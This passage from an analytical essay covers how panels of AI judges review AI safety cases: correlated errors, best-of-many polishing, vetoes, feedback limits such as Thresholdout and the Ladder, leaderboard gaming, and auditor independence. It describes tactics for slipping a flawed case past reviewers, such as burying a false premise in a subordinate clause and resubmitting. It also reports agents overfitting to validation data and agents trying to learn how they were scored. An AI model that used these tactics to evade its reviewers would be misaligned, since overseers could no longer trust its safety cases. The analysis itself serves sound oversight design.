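Suppose three judges all give draft A an 8 and draft B a 6. Draft A may be two points better, or the drafts may be equally sound and all three judges may overrate A by two points because of its confident tone. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on the scores alone can tell which is true. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that adding any amount to a draft's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Finding a shared error takes evidence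 from outside the panel, such as an accident record that contradicts a premise.

Another AI judge is a poor source of such evidence. If researchers measure quality with one held-out judge, random noise in that judge's scores looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems, which have right answers, and −0.21 on open-ended questions, which are closer to a safety case.

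Afrin and Shihab also bound the score inflation when an author picks the best of K candidates by the panel's average score. Leaving aside any constant generosity of the panel, the expected inflation is at most

√(2v ln K)

Here v is the variance of the panel's average error, which equals the variance of one judge's error divided by the effective number of votes. The bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of K, so increasing K from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the bound by only 41%.

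The table applies this to an author who writes 100 equally sound wordings of a case, scores them all with the panel that also decides on approval, and submits the one with the highest score. The last column is for a flawed case that deserves a score two standard deviations below the pass mark, as in the first section.

| Panel | Variance of its error | Expected inflation | Upper bound | Chance that the flawed case passes |
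|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.00 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 90% |
| Nine judges, correlation 0.391 | 0.46 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 15% |
| Nine independent judges | 0.11 | 0.8 | 1.0 | about 1 in 10 million |

*Inflation and bound in standard deviations of one judge's error.*

Nine correlated judges remove about a third of the inflation, compared with two thirds for nine independent judges. Near a pass mark, even the smaller reduction cuts the flawed case's chance of passing from 90% to 15%. But a single held-out reviewer does about as well, at 14% for a correlation of 0.4, and requires a ninth as much reviewing. Combining the two measures, so that the author drafts against one judge and nine others decide, lowers the chance to about 4%.

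The table uses Kohli's correlation of 0.391, which describes which questions judges get wrong, a slightly different thing from how they respond to rewording, as in the example. The figure is still similar to the share of the gain, a third to a half, that remained after a change of model family in the rewritten papers. The bound also requires that extreme errors be no more common than under a bell curve. When the author revises in response to earlier scores, the bound holds only if the panel's errors stay unbiased at every step, and an author who writes to please the panel is likely to break that condition.

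### Five judges in all 31 combinations

Afrin and Shihab tested the theory with five small reward models as judges: three versions of one model and one each from two other families. They tried all 31 possible panels of one to five judges. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school math problems, and each panel picked the answer it scored highest. Because the problems have known answers, Afrin and Shihab could compare the panel's score with whether the answer was correct. They kept 120 problems for the final test.

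When choosing among all 32 answers, the five-judge panel overstated the quality of its chosen answer by 0.107 less than single judges did on average, on a scale where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The quality of the chosen answers rose by only 0.028 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.058), or about three more correct choices per hundred problems. The panel chose a correct answer for 12 of the 120 problems, although 44 of them had at least one correct answer among the 32.

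More complex ways of combining the scores did not clearly beat the plain average, which found 12 correct answers. Taking the lowest score, penalizing disagreement and weighting judges by how their errors correlate each found 13. A published method for modeling shared errors found 11, and the best single judge found 9. None of these differences from the plain average was distinguishable from chance. Kohli found a similar result with voting, where the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

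In an earlier audit by Afrin and Shihab, going from one reward model to four from three families cut the overstatement by 33% with one answer-writing model and by 46% with another. The shortfall in quality from the best available answer shrank by only 10% and 16%, respectively. But the audit used only one four-judge panel and measured quality with another reward model.

These reward models were small and old, and the main audit covered one task with a writer that solved only 3% of the problems per attempt. With so few correct answers available, no panel could have raised quality by much. For a safety case, reducing overstatement is useful even if the panel gets no better at choosing between drafts.

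Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn their theory into a guarantee for a particular panel. With 80 pairs of answers of known quality, the guarantee was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs, which rules it out for safety cases.

### What makes a panel diverse

Using judges from different companies reduced correlation only slightly in Kohli's test. The average was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The most similar pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard pairs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same patterns more widely, with correlations higher among accurate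 models and among models from the same developer.

Model family mattered much more for the rewritten papers, perhaps because models from different companies misread the same arguments but rate different prose highly. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also gives a reason to keep the author's own model family off the panel. It tested judges from four families and found that each family's presence on a panel shifted verdicts in favor of its own answers.

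Li and colleagues show that the choice of members can matter more than their number. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges for a task and replaced at most two of them. The best swaps replaced judges ranked in the top six with judges ranked 15th or lower, which made the panel more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The strong judges had been largely redundant. But the team chose and tested the panels on the same questions, so the gain on new questions would probably be smaller.

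Changing the judges' instructions doesn't help much either. When Kohli reworded the prompt, the nine judges were worth 2.17 votes. When they reasoned step by step, they were worth 1.94, because their reasoning led them to the same mistakes. Using a different kind of model may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 items that a cheaper, faster type of judge had got wrong with high confidence. The language models repeated 80, 81 and 81 of the errors. Some of these may not be real errors, since the human raters had been unanimous on just 5 of 72 items in a similar sample.

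A different method of checking is more promising. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models judge 3,241 programming solutions without running the code, then replaced one randomly chosen vote with the result of running about a fifth of the problem's tests. Accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%, although the effective number of votes hardly changed (from 2.61 to 2.57). Changing one vote can only reverse a 4–3 decision, so the whole gain came from the 16% of solutions on which the panel had split 4–3. The effective number of votes is an average over all the solutions, so it doesn't reflect a gain confined to close votes.

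In one of these close votes, the panel rejected a solution 4–3 even though it used a short, correct formula. One judge based its rejection on its own mistaken derivation. Running the code showed that the solution worked. A judge that reads an argument can be persuaded by a confident but wrong derivation, which would not affect the result of a test.

The tests alone were right 87.6% of the time, more than any version of the panel. They had an unfair advantage, because they were part of the full set of tests that defined which solutions were correct, so they could never reject a correct one. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat strong evidence as one vote among many. If a reviewer reruns a stealth test from a safety case and the model shows the ability it was claimed to lack, eight favorable readings of the text should not outweigh that result. Running the tests also took much less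 time, 0.05 seconds per solution compared with 5.7 seconds for one judge.

No such test exists for the step from test results to deployment. A formal logic checker could confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it would not detect the false premise in the Knight Capital example. Panel members could also review different evidence, with one reading the raw logs and another the accident history of similar systems. Nobody appears to have measured how much independence that would add for safety cases.

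People are another source of variety. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people and four AI models on spotting synthetic images in legal evidence. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84, while people's correlation with any one model was 0.26 to 0.34. Using middle values from these ranges, Kish's formula gives 1.2 independent votes for four models correlated at 0.75, and 1.5 for one model and one person correlated at 0.30. The pair is more accurate than the four models, however, only if the person is good at the task.

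Results from forecasting are less encouraging. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), human and model errors were positively correlated, quite strongly on one set of questions. The researchers prompted the models to correct for human errors, argue against the human view or rely on different information. Model errors were negatively correlated with human errors in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

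A judge is worth adding to a panel only if it contributes something the existing judges don't. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) measures this on a small set of cases with known answers, and drops any judge that adds nothing, calling it a "copy". On one set of human preferences, a full panel was right 61.9% of the time and the best single judge 62.6%. On code that might pass its public tests but fail hidden ones, a selected panel that could include an automatic test reached 99.0% with an average of 1.7 judges, compared with 96.2% for the full panel. To do this for safety cases, a developer would have to build a set with known answers, for example by planting errors in old cases.

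### The price of a veto

Under a plain average or a majority vote, eight reviewers can override one who has noticed a fatal flaw, so the case passes if only one panel member remembers Knight Capital. Requiring unanimity fixes this, but it also lets any one reviewer's mistake block a sound case.

The same score model shows the size of the trade-off. Suppose each reviewer alone would reject 10% of sound cases and approve 10% of flawed ones, and the author submits each case once without polishing it.

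| Rule | Sound cases rejected | Flawed cases approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of nine, correlation 0.391 | 3% | 3% |
| All nine, correlation 0.391 | 43% | 0.06% |
| All nine, independent | 61% | 1 in a billion |

Requiring unanimity rejects fewer sound cases when reviewers' errors are correlated, because reviewers who share their errors also tend to approve the same sound cases. The 0.06% figure is probably too low. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 models and found that, on open-ended math, code and science questions, all the models fail together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as average correlations imply.

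Experiments with real judges show the same trade-off. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, formed every possible panel from six open models and had them check 492 database queries. A panel accepted a query only if every member approved it. Some single judges accepted more than 60% of the wrong queries. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones. Panels that included the weaker models tended to do worst.

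When a panel must approve unanimously, its strictest member matters most. In Shu's experiment, 80.4% of the solutions were correct, yet one of the seven judges rejected 52.6% of them all. Even if that judge caught every wrong solution, it must have rejected at least 41% of the correct ones, and so would any panel that needed its approval. Another judge rejected only 10.5% of the solutions and was far more accurate. A developer should therefore measure each reviewer's rejection rate on cases of known quality before giving them a veto.

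A narrower veto does less harm, but it still reduces accuracy. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined cases where fact-checking panels of three models gave a firm verdict on a claim even though the evidence conflicted. In almost half of these errors, one judge had correctly reported the conflict and the other two had outvoted it. Under a rule that allowed a firm verdict only if no judge reported a conflict, the panel caught 89% of the conflicts. But the rule lowered the panel's accuracy on ordinary claims, where the evidence pointed one way, from 78% to 67%.

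A safety review could let any reviewer veto a case by naming a specific counter-example. The veto would hold until someone answers the counter-example, while a low score with no stated reason would count only toward the average. This would let the one reviewer who remembers Knight Capital block the case without giving the same power to a reviewer who is merely strict. Nobody appears to have tested this rule, and it depends on someone outside the author's team deciding whether the answer is good enough.

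False rejections also lead to more resubmissions. A developer whose sound case was rejected has good reason to revise it and try again, and outsiders can't distinguish this from a developer polishing a flawed case.

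## Limiting what authors learn from a rejection: test sets and leaderboards

Authors learn something about the reviewer from every verdict. Suppose a reviewer rejects a safety case that openly states the false premise from the Knight Capital example. The author moves the premise into a subordinate clause, changes nothing else and resubmits. This time the reviewer approves. The author knows that this reviewer overlooks premises in subordinate clauses, and can use that in every later case. A yes or no carries at most one bit, a score from 1 to 10 carries up to 3.3 bits, and a page of comments can carry far more.

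Resubmitting also helps an author who learns nothing, because each attempt gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake in the author's favor.

### Ten submissions instead of one

In the first section's example, the drafting judge overrated the wording it scored highest out of 100 equally sound ones by 2.5 standard deviations, while a held-out reviewer whose errors correlated with the judge's at 0.4 overrated it by only 1.0. But the author could repeat this ten times, with 100 new wordings each time, and submit all ten winners to the same held-out reviewer, needing only one to be approved.

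1. The reviewer's error on each winner is 0.4 times the drafting judge's error, plus a remainder that has nothing to do with the judge. It averages 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0.
2. This error varies from one winner to the next. The remainder has a variance of 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, and variation in the judge's own error adds about 0.03. The standard deviation is therefore √0.87, or 0.93.
3. The highest of ten draws lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the reviewer overrates the luckiest winner by 1.0 + 1.54 × 0.93 = 2.4.

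| Submissions allowed | Inflation of the luckiest version, correlation 0.4 | Chance that a flawed case passes, correlation 0.4 | Chance that a flawed case passes, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 14% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 37% | 88% |
| 10 | 2.4 | 78% | over 99% |

*Inflation in standard deviations of a reviewer's error. The flawed case deserves a score two standard deviations below the pass mark.*

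Ten attempts restore almost all the inflation that the held-out reviewer removed. The reviewer in this example returns only a yes or no, so there are no comments to withhold, and only a limit on submissions would have helped.

The calculation assumes a bell curve, a reviewer who judges each version without remembering the previous one, and independent errors on all ten. Errors on similar drafts are not really independent. If half the variance in the reviewer's error were shared by all ten versions, the luckiest would reach only 2.0. An author who adjusts each version in response to comments could get above 2.4.

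### The reusable holdout

Machine learning researchers have the same problem with a test set, or holdout set, which is data they hold back to check a model on examples it has not seen. If they check the model many times and adjust it after each check, it begins to fit the quirks of those particular examples, which is called overfitting.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout that controls access to the holdout set. The analyst can study the training data freely but can query the holdout set only through the algorithm, for example to ask how accurate a model is.

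1. The program starts with a tolerance, such as 0.04, and a budget that limits how often it may disclose a disagreement.
2. For each question, it works out the answer on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. It compares the difference between the two answers with the tolerance, after adding some random noise to the tolerance.
4. If the difference is smaller, the program returns the training answer. The analyst could have calculated that answer alone, and so learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
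5. If the difference is larger, the program returns the holdout answer with noise added and takes one from the budget. Once the budget runs out, it answers no more questions.

The noise hides the influence of any single record, so the analyst cannot tune a model to individual holdout records. Dwork and colleagues prove that if the holdout is large enough, then with high probability every answer stays within a chosen margin of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them reveal a disagreement.

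To test the method, they generated 20,000 records with 10,000 attributes each and gave every record a random label, so no model could predict the labels of new records with more than 50% accuracy. The analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training half and the holdout half, then combined the best 500 into a model. With an ordinary holdout, the model appeared to be over 63% accurate. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was correct to within the tolerance of 0.04. In a second test, 20 of the attributes were related to the label, and Thresholdout did not stop the analyst from finding a good model.

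The proof requires far more data than this. Under its formula, keeping 100 answers within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence, while allowing ten disclosed disagreements, takes about 14 million holdout records. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in the experiment and say the proof's settings are not meant for direct use.

### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a simpler method for competitions in which a public leaderboard shows each team's best score on hidden data. The method works because the leaderboard has to be accurate only about the best submission so far and doesn't have to report scores for the rest.

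1. The program scores each new submission on the hidden data.
2. If the submission beats the team's previous best by more than a set margin, the program publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
3. Otherwise it publishes the previous best again.

Suppose the margin is 0.01 and a team's best error rate is 0.30. Submissions with error rates of 0.295 and 0.35 both leave the leaderboard at 0.30, so the team cannot tell a slight improvement from a much worse result. A submission with 0.286 changes the leaderboard to 0.29. The margin hides small differences between submissions, which are mostly noise.

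An attack that requires no skill shows why this matters. The attacker submits lists of random answers, keeps those that happen to score better than chance, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each kept list is right slightly more than half the time, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, with 500 random lists and 4,000 hidden labels, the vote would score about 58%, but it would do no better than 50% on new questions.

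Blum and Hardt simulated this attack with 4,000 leaderboard labels. Kaggle's usual method, which reports every score almost exactly, gave the attacker a strongly inflated score. Under the Ladder, the score stayed within the range expected from chance, even though they adapted the attack to exploit the Ladder. Each record set by a random list makes the next one harder to set, so the attacker receives very few useful answers.

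With k submissions and n hidden examples, the error under the usual method can grow in proportion to √(k/n). The Ladder's error grows at most as the cube root of log(kn)/n, so it rises very slowly as submissions accumulate. Blum and Hardt also built a version that sets its own margin by testing whether an improvement is larger than chance would usually produce. When they applied it to 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a photo-rating competition, the rankings hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result shows only that the Ladder does little harm to honest competitors.

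Blum and Hardt's simplest version tracks each team's best score separately, so it depends on each team having only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculated that the hidden test set has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A limit on safety case submissions has the same weakness if a developer can submit through a subsidiary or approach several reviewers. The limit would have to apply to the AI system under review, whoever submits the case.

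### Kaggle and Chatbot Arena

Repeated testing has done much less harm in ordinary competitions than these attacks suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction contests. Each had at least 1,000 submissions, and one had more than 35,000. Kaggle divides its hidden test data in two. Teams see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but their scores on the private part decide the winner. A team that has overfitted to the public part will do worse on the private part.

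In the 34 competitions that Kaggle scored by simple accuracy, the average gap between scores on the two parts of the test set was mostly within two percentage points, and it was positive about as often as negative. The five competitions with larger gaps had very small test sets or had not split their data at random. The top 10% of submissions showed some signs of overfitting, usually of less than one percentage point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to guard against overfitting, and they question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes machine learning more reliable.

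Their result is good evidence about Kaggle, but safety case authors have different incentives. A Kaggle team gains nothing by fooling the public leaderboard, because the prize depends on the private scores. A safety case author succeeds as soon as the reviewer approves the case, and no private score follows. Kaggle also limits how often teams can submit, as Blum and Hardt note, so the competitions do not show what happens without a limit.

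On Chatbot Arena, the public score was itself the prize. Visitors to the site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a rating. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.)

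Singh and colleagues tried this by submitting two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Their simulations also showed a gain from private testing, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for its size, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

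LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only the higher of two noisy scores will, on average, overstate its model's performance. The margins were about ±21 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 11 if they are 95% intervals. The best of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points too high by luck.

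According to The Decoder, LMArena also argued that any company may submit as many versions as the site has room for, and that early testing is good if it helps models match people's preferences. Feedback from the site does help models do well there. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test closely related to the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

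"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Arena's policy (2026) now requires companies to confirm in writing that the model they tested early is the one they will release, and Arena removes the score if the model is not public within two weeks. These rules prevent a company from advertising a score for a model that nobody can use, but a company could still test many versions and release the one with the luckiest score.

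### Richer feedback and AI researchers

Later work suggests that the danger depends heavily on how detailed the feedback is. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studied leaderboards that report several criteria. On a leaderboard with a single ranking, a submission reveals something only if it sets a new record. With several criteria, a submission that is worse overall can still be the best for someone who cares mostly about one of them, so many more submissions reveal something.

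Allouah and Duchi prove that the test set size needed in the worst case rises steeply with the number of criteria. If the number of criteria is fixed, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to a million triples the required size. With enough criteria, it has to grow with the square root of the number of submissions, and the same increase multiplies the required size by 100. The number of criteria needed for this to happen grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

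They also attacked four language model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each, using a method similar to the majority vote described above. When the leaderboard reported results for each criterion, the attacker came first on the reused test questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when it reported only new overall records. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than anyone would make for a safety case, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. Still, a reviewer who scores every section of a rejected case reveals much more than one who gives a single score.

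*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) suggests that authors can make progress with little feedback. In its experiments, AI agents running on Claude Opus developed models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modeling. Some agents saw a full score after each attempt, while others learned only whether the attempt had beaten their previous best. The agents with this one-bit feedback did at least as well as the others.

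Bertran and colleagues think this is because successful strategies are simple. A fresh agent could largely reproduce the results from a 32-token prompt (a token is a word or part of one) without seeing the first agent's code or any test scores. A strategy that short can contain little information about the quirks of a particular test set.

In another experiment, the agents did overfit. They had direct access to the validation data, which served as the test set during development, and instructions to maximize their score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data they had never seen. When fresh agents worked from short descriptions of the original agents' strategies, the false gains disappeared.

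This experiment is encouraging for limited feedback because it shows that agents can manage without exact scores. But even an exact score contains no reasons, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether agents can manage without criticism. The agents could also test ideas on their own training data, whereas an author has no comparable way to discover a false premise that the drafting judge missed.

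### One safety case instead of thousands of test items

Part of the theory applies to safety cases. Dwork and colleagues prove a simple counting rule that holds for any source of data. Suppose that every text an author might submit, if chosen without any feedback, has at most a probability β of wrongly passing, and that the feedback so far could have taken N different forms. Then for a text chosen in light of that feedback,

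chance of wrongly passing ≤ N × β

A reviewer who approves or rejects cases can replace the hidden data here, if the author knows nothing beforehand about that reviewer's particular tastes. If the reviewer returns only a yes or no and the author stops at the first approval, the only possible history before the tenth submission is nine rejections. N is therefore 1 on every attempt, and the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is at most 10β. If the reviewer instead grades each rejected case on a four-step scale, nine rejections can take 4⁹ = 262,144 different forms. This is a worst case, since no real author could exploit every form.

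With a test set of 10,000 independent examples, the chance that a fixed model's score is off by more than five points is less than one in 10²¹, which is still negligible when multiplied by 262,144. For one reviewer and one flawed safety case, β was far larger, at 2% without polishing and 14% with it, so even a few extra attempts matter.

The formula that Bertran and colleagues use shows the same difference. With 5,000 test examples and up to 50 attempts, it guarantees that the first score is accurate to within 2.4 percentage points. The margin grows only to 4.7 points for the seventh record, even though about 14 million sequences of answers could have led to it. If a panel of nine reviewers replaced the 5,000 examples, the margin would be 56 points for the first submission.

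The theory also assumes that the labels in the test set are correct, so the only error comes from having too few examples. But a reviewer can misjudge every case in the same way, and reading more cases doesn't correct the error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that new test items scored by the same biased judge can expose memorized answers but miss a shortcut that fools the judge.

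The test set must also be independent of the author before the first submission. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) offers a method for AI systems that improve themselves while reusing one benchmark. Its guarantee assumes that the benchmark is independent of the original system, the system's development data and any randomness in the system's proposals. An AI reviewer from the same model family as the AI author would probably not meet that condition, because the two already share training data.

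These methods suit the test results inside a safety case much better than the argument around them. A developer could use the Ladder to control access to several thousand hidden honesty tests, so that the pass rate in the safety case stays accurate after months of development. But a few reviewers reading one document would still have to judge whether that pass rate means the system is safe to deploy.

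### What to tell an author whose case has failed

A critique that cites Knight Capital as a counterexample lets an honest author withdraw the false premise and look for a better argument. It also lets a less honest author add a paragraph explaining why Knight Capital was a special case. The reviewer cannot give this information only to the honest author. If a case has 20 premises and one is false, the author needs log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits to identify it, and a single yes or no gives at most one bit.

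Full critiques may fix fewer problems than reviewers hope. In the simulated conference described earlier, revisions improved only 47% of the problems that rewording could fix. *Feedback Friction* (2025) tested older language models on nine tasks with clear right answers and found that they struggled to make full use of feedback. More capable authors will be better at both using a critique and evading it.

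The table compares ways of handling a rejection, using the same flawed case as before and a correlation of 0.4 between any two reviewers. An author can submit twice, except in the row that caps submissions at one, and picks the best of 100 wordings each time.

| Design | Help in fixing a real flaw | Chance that the flawed case passes |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict, same reviewer | Very little | 26% |
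| Category of flaw, such as "unsupported premise" | Some | 26–91% |
| Full critique, same reviewer | Most | Up to 91% |
| Cap of one submission | None | 14% |
| Bare verdict, with a log of all submissions | Very little | 26%, or less if the log exposes a cosmetic revision |
| Full critique, then a new reviewer | Most | Up to 30% |

*The upper figures assume that one critique teaches the author how that reviewer would rate any wording.*

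Kaggle already uses a cap, Singh and colleagues propose both a cap and a public record for Chatbot Arena, and Bertran and colleagues tested giving AI researchers only a verdict. Telling authors the category of flaw, or giving them a critique and then assigning a new reviewer, are my illustrations, since no source here proposes either for safety cases.

Giving the author a full critique and then assigning a new reviewer looks like the best compromise. The flawed case passes at most 30% of the time, only slightly more often than with two bare verdicts, and an honest author learns what was wrong. But the first reviewer effectively becomes a drafting judge, so the advantage shrinks if the two reviewers share most of their errors. Each rejection also uses up a reviewer. The number of submissions still needs a cap, because with three submissions the flawed case passes up to 45% of the time, compared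 with 37% for bare verdicts.

Whether to tell authors the category of flaw is harder to judge. "Unsupported premise" might narrow an honest author's search from 20 premises to four without revealing which counter-example the reviewer had in mind. But a long list of precise categories would reveal almost as much as a full critique, and an author could work out where each category begins and ends by resubmitting altered versions of the argument.

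Caps on resubmissions are easy to apply, and they limit both how much authors can learn from rejections and their chances of passing by luck. But a strict cap also penalizes honest mistakes. If a sound case fails because one test was badly explained, the developer may have to wait months to resubmit. A cap could instead count only resubmissions without new evidence or a changed argument, though someone outside the author's team would have to decide what counts as a change.

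A log makes that decision possible because it lets someone compare versions and see whether the author withdrew the false premise or only moved it to a less conspicuous place. Decision-makers can also use the log to allow for the number of attempts. To keep a flawed case's chance of passing at least once in ten submissions at 14%, they would have to set the pass mark about one standard deviation higher from the start, and sound cases would have to clear the higher mark too. If the log includes the reviewers' reasons, future authors should not be able to study it, because they could learn what those reviewers miss.

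Withholding feedback works only while authors cannot get it elsewhere, so it depends on good security. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents in a July 2026 hacking incident seemed mainly to want to learn how they were being scored.

The short descriptions that Bertran and colleagues used could be adapted into a check that requires no secrecy. A developer could have a new author write another version of the safety case from only the evidence and a brief summary of the argument, then send it to the reviewer who approved the original. If the reviewer rejects the new version, the approval may have depended on the original's wording. Nobody appears to have tried this with safety cases. The check would not catch a false premise that remains in the summary, but a reviewer is more likely to notice the premise in a short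 text.

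## Human auditors: random assignment in Gujarat and mandatory rotation in finance

The reviewers in the earlier sections make honest mistakes, but a human auditor may also have a reason to approve a report they know is wrong, because the company under audit usually chooses and pays them. After years of working with the same managers, an auditor may trust them too readily. Governments have tried taking the choice of auditor away from the company and making companies change auditors after a fixed number of years. The best evidence on taking away the choice comes from pollution audits in India, while most of the evidence on forced changes comes from company accounts in Europe.

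### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India, to test a new way of hiring auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Gujarat had required yearly audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. In the class of factories they studied, each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollutants, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

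The safeguards looked strict, since the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports and close plants that broke the limits. Its rotation rule also barred any firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

In practice, regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, so many auditors probably did not take all the readings. Plants could shop around for a favorable report, so a reputation for leniency won an auditor more business than a reputation for accuracy.

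The two-year experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool paid, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Checks | Very little oversight | Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
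| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The colleges that repeated the readings never audited these plants. Their engineers usually arrived within a couple of weeks of the auditor and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the researchers ranked auditors by how closely their figures matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

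Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported airborne particles within the legal limit at 93% of these plants, but the repeat readings were within it at only 41%. Many auditors had apparently written down a number just low enough to pass, since 73% of their readings lay between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

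Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 84% of readings as within the limits, but 56% of the repeat readings were. The new system reduced this gap of 29 percentage points by 23 points, or 81%. About 30% of plants filed no report in a given year, and when Duflo and colleagues adjusted for this, the reduction was 19 points.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. Under the new system, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the result.

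The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group contribute to that figure, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because most of the improvement came from the worst polluters. Honest audits changed behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit.

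Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. They also warn that the effect could fade over a longer period, for instance if the engineers who repeat the readings began colluding with the auditors.

### What random assignment contributed

The experiment does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues introduced it together with the central pool and the repeat readings, because they had too few plants to test each part separately.

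The parts also depend on one another. If auditors were paid from a pool but plants still chose them, plants could keep picking lenient ones. If the regulator assigned auditors but never checked their work, an auditor could keep the fee without taking readings, or accept a bribe. Assignment would also do little if the fee were too low to cover the measurements.

Only the reward for accuracy began later, so there is some separate evidence about it. Reported pollution under the new system fell through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the reward began. The researchers did not randomize when the reward started, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump. The evidence for the repeat readings is weaker. After the engineers visited an old-system plant, its audit firm reported more accurately at other old-system plants, probably because it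 realized that someone might check those too. The evidence for assignment is the least direct, although reports were more truthful from the first season, before the reward began.

Random assignment does stop a developer from choosing a reviewer who has already privately approved its safety case. In the first section's example, a flawed safety case that nobody has polished passes about 2% of the time. If the developer can privately ask five reviewers, whose errors correlate at 0.4, and then name one who approves as the official reviewer, the chance rises to about 9% with the same text. If someone else picks the reviewer at random, it stays at about 2%.

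A time limit can do little to prevent misreporting when the audited company picks the next auditor. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors misreported on this scale even though a three-year limit was in force. Under mandatory rotation in finance, the company also chooses its next auditor.

### Europe's limits on audit firms

An audit firm checks a listed company's accounts before investors rely on them. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, the European Union (EU) decided that many companies had kept the same audit firm for too long. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies* (de Jong, Hijink and in 't Veld, 2020) describes the rotation rule that the EU adopted in 2014, which took effect in June 2016.

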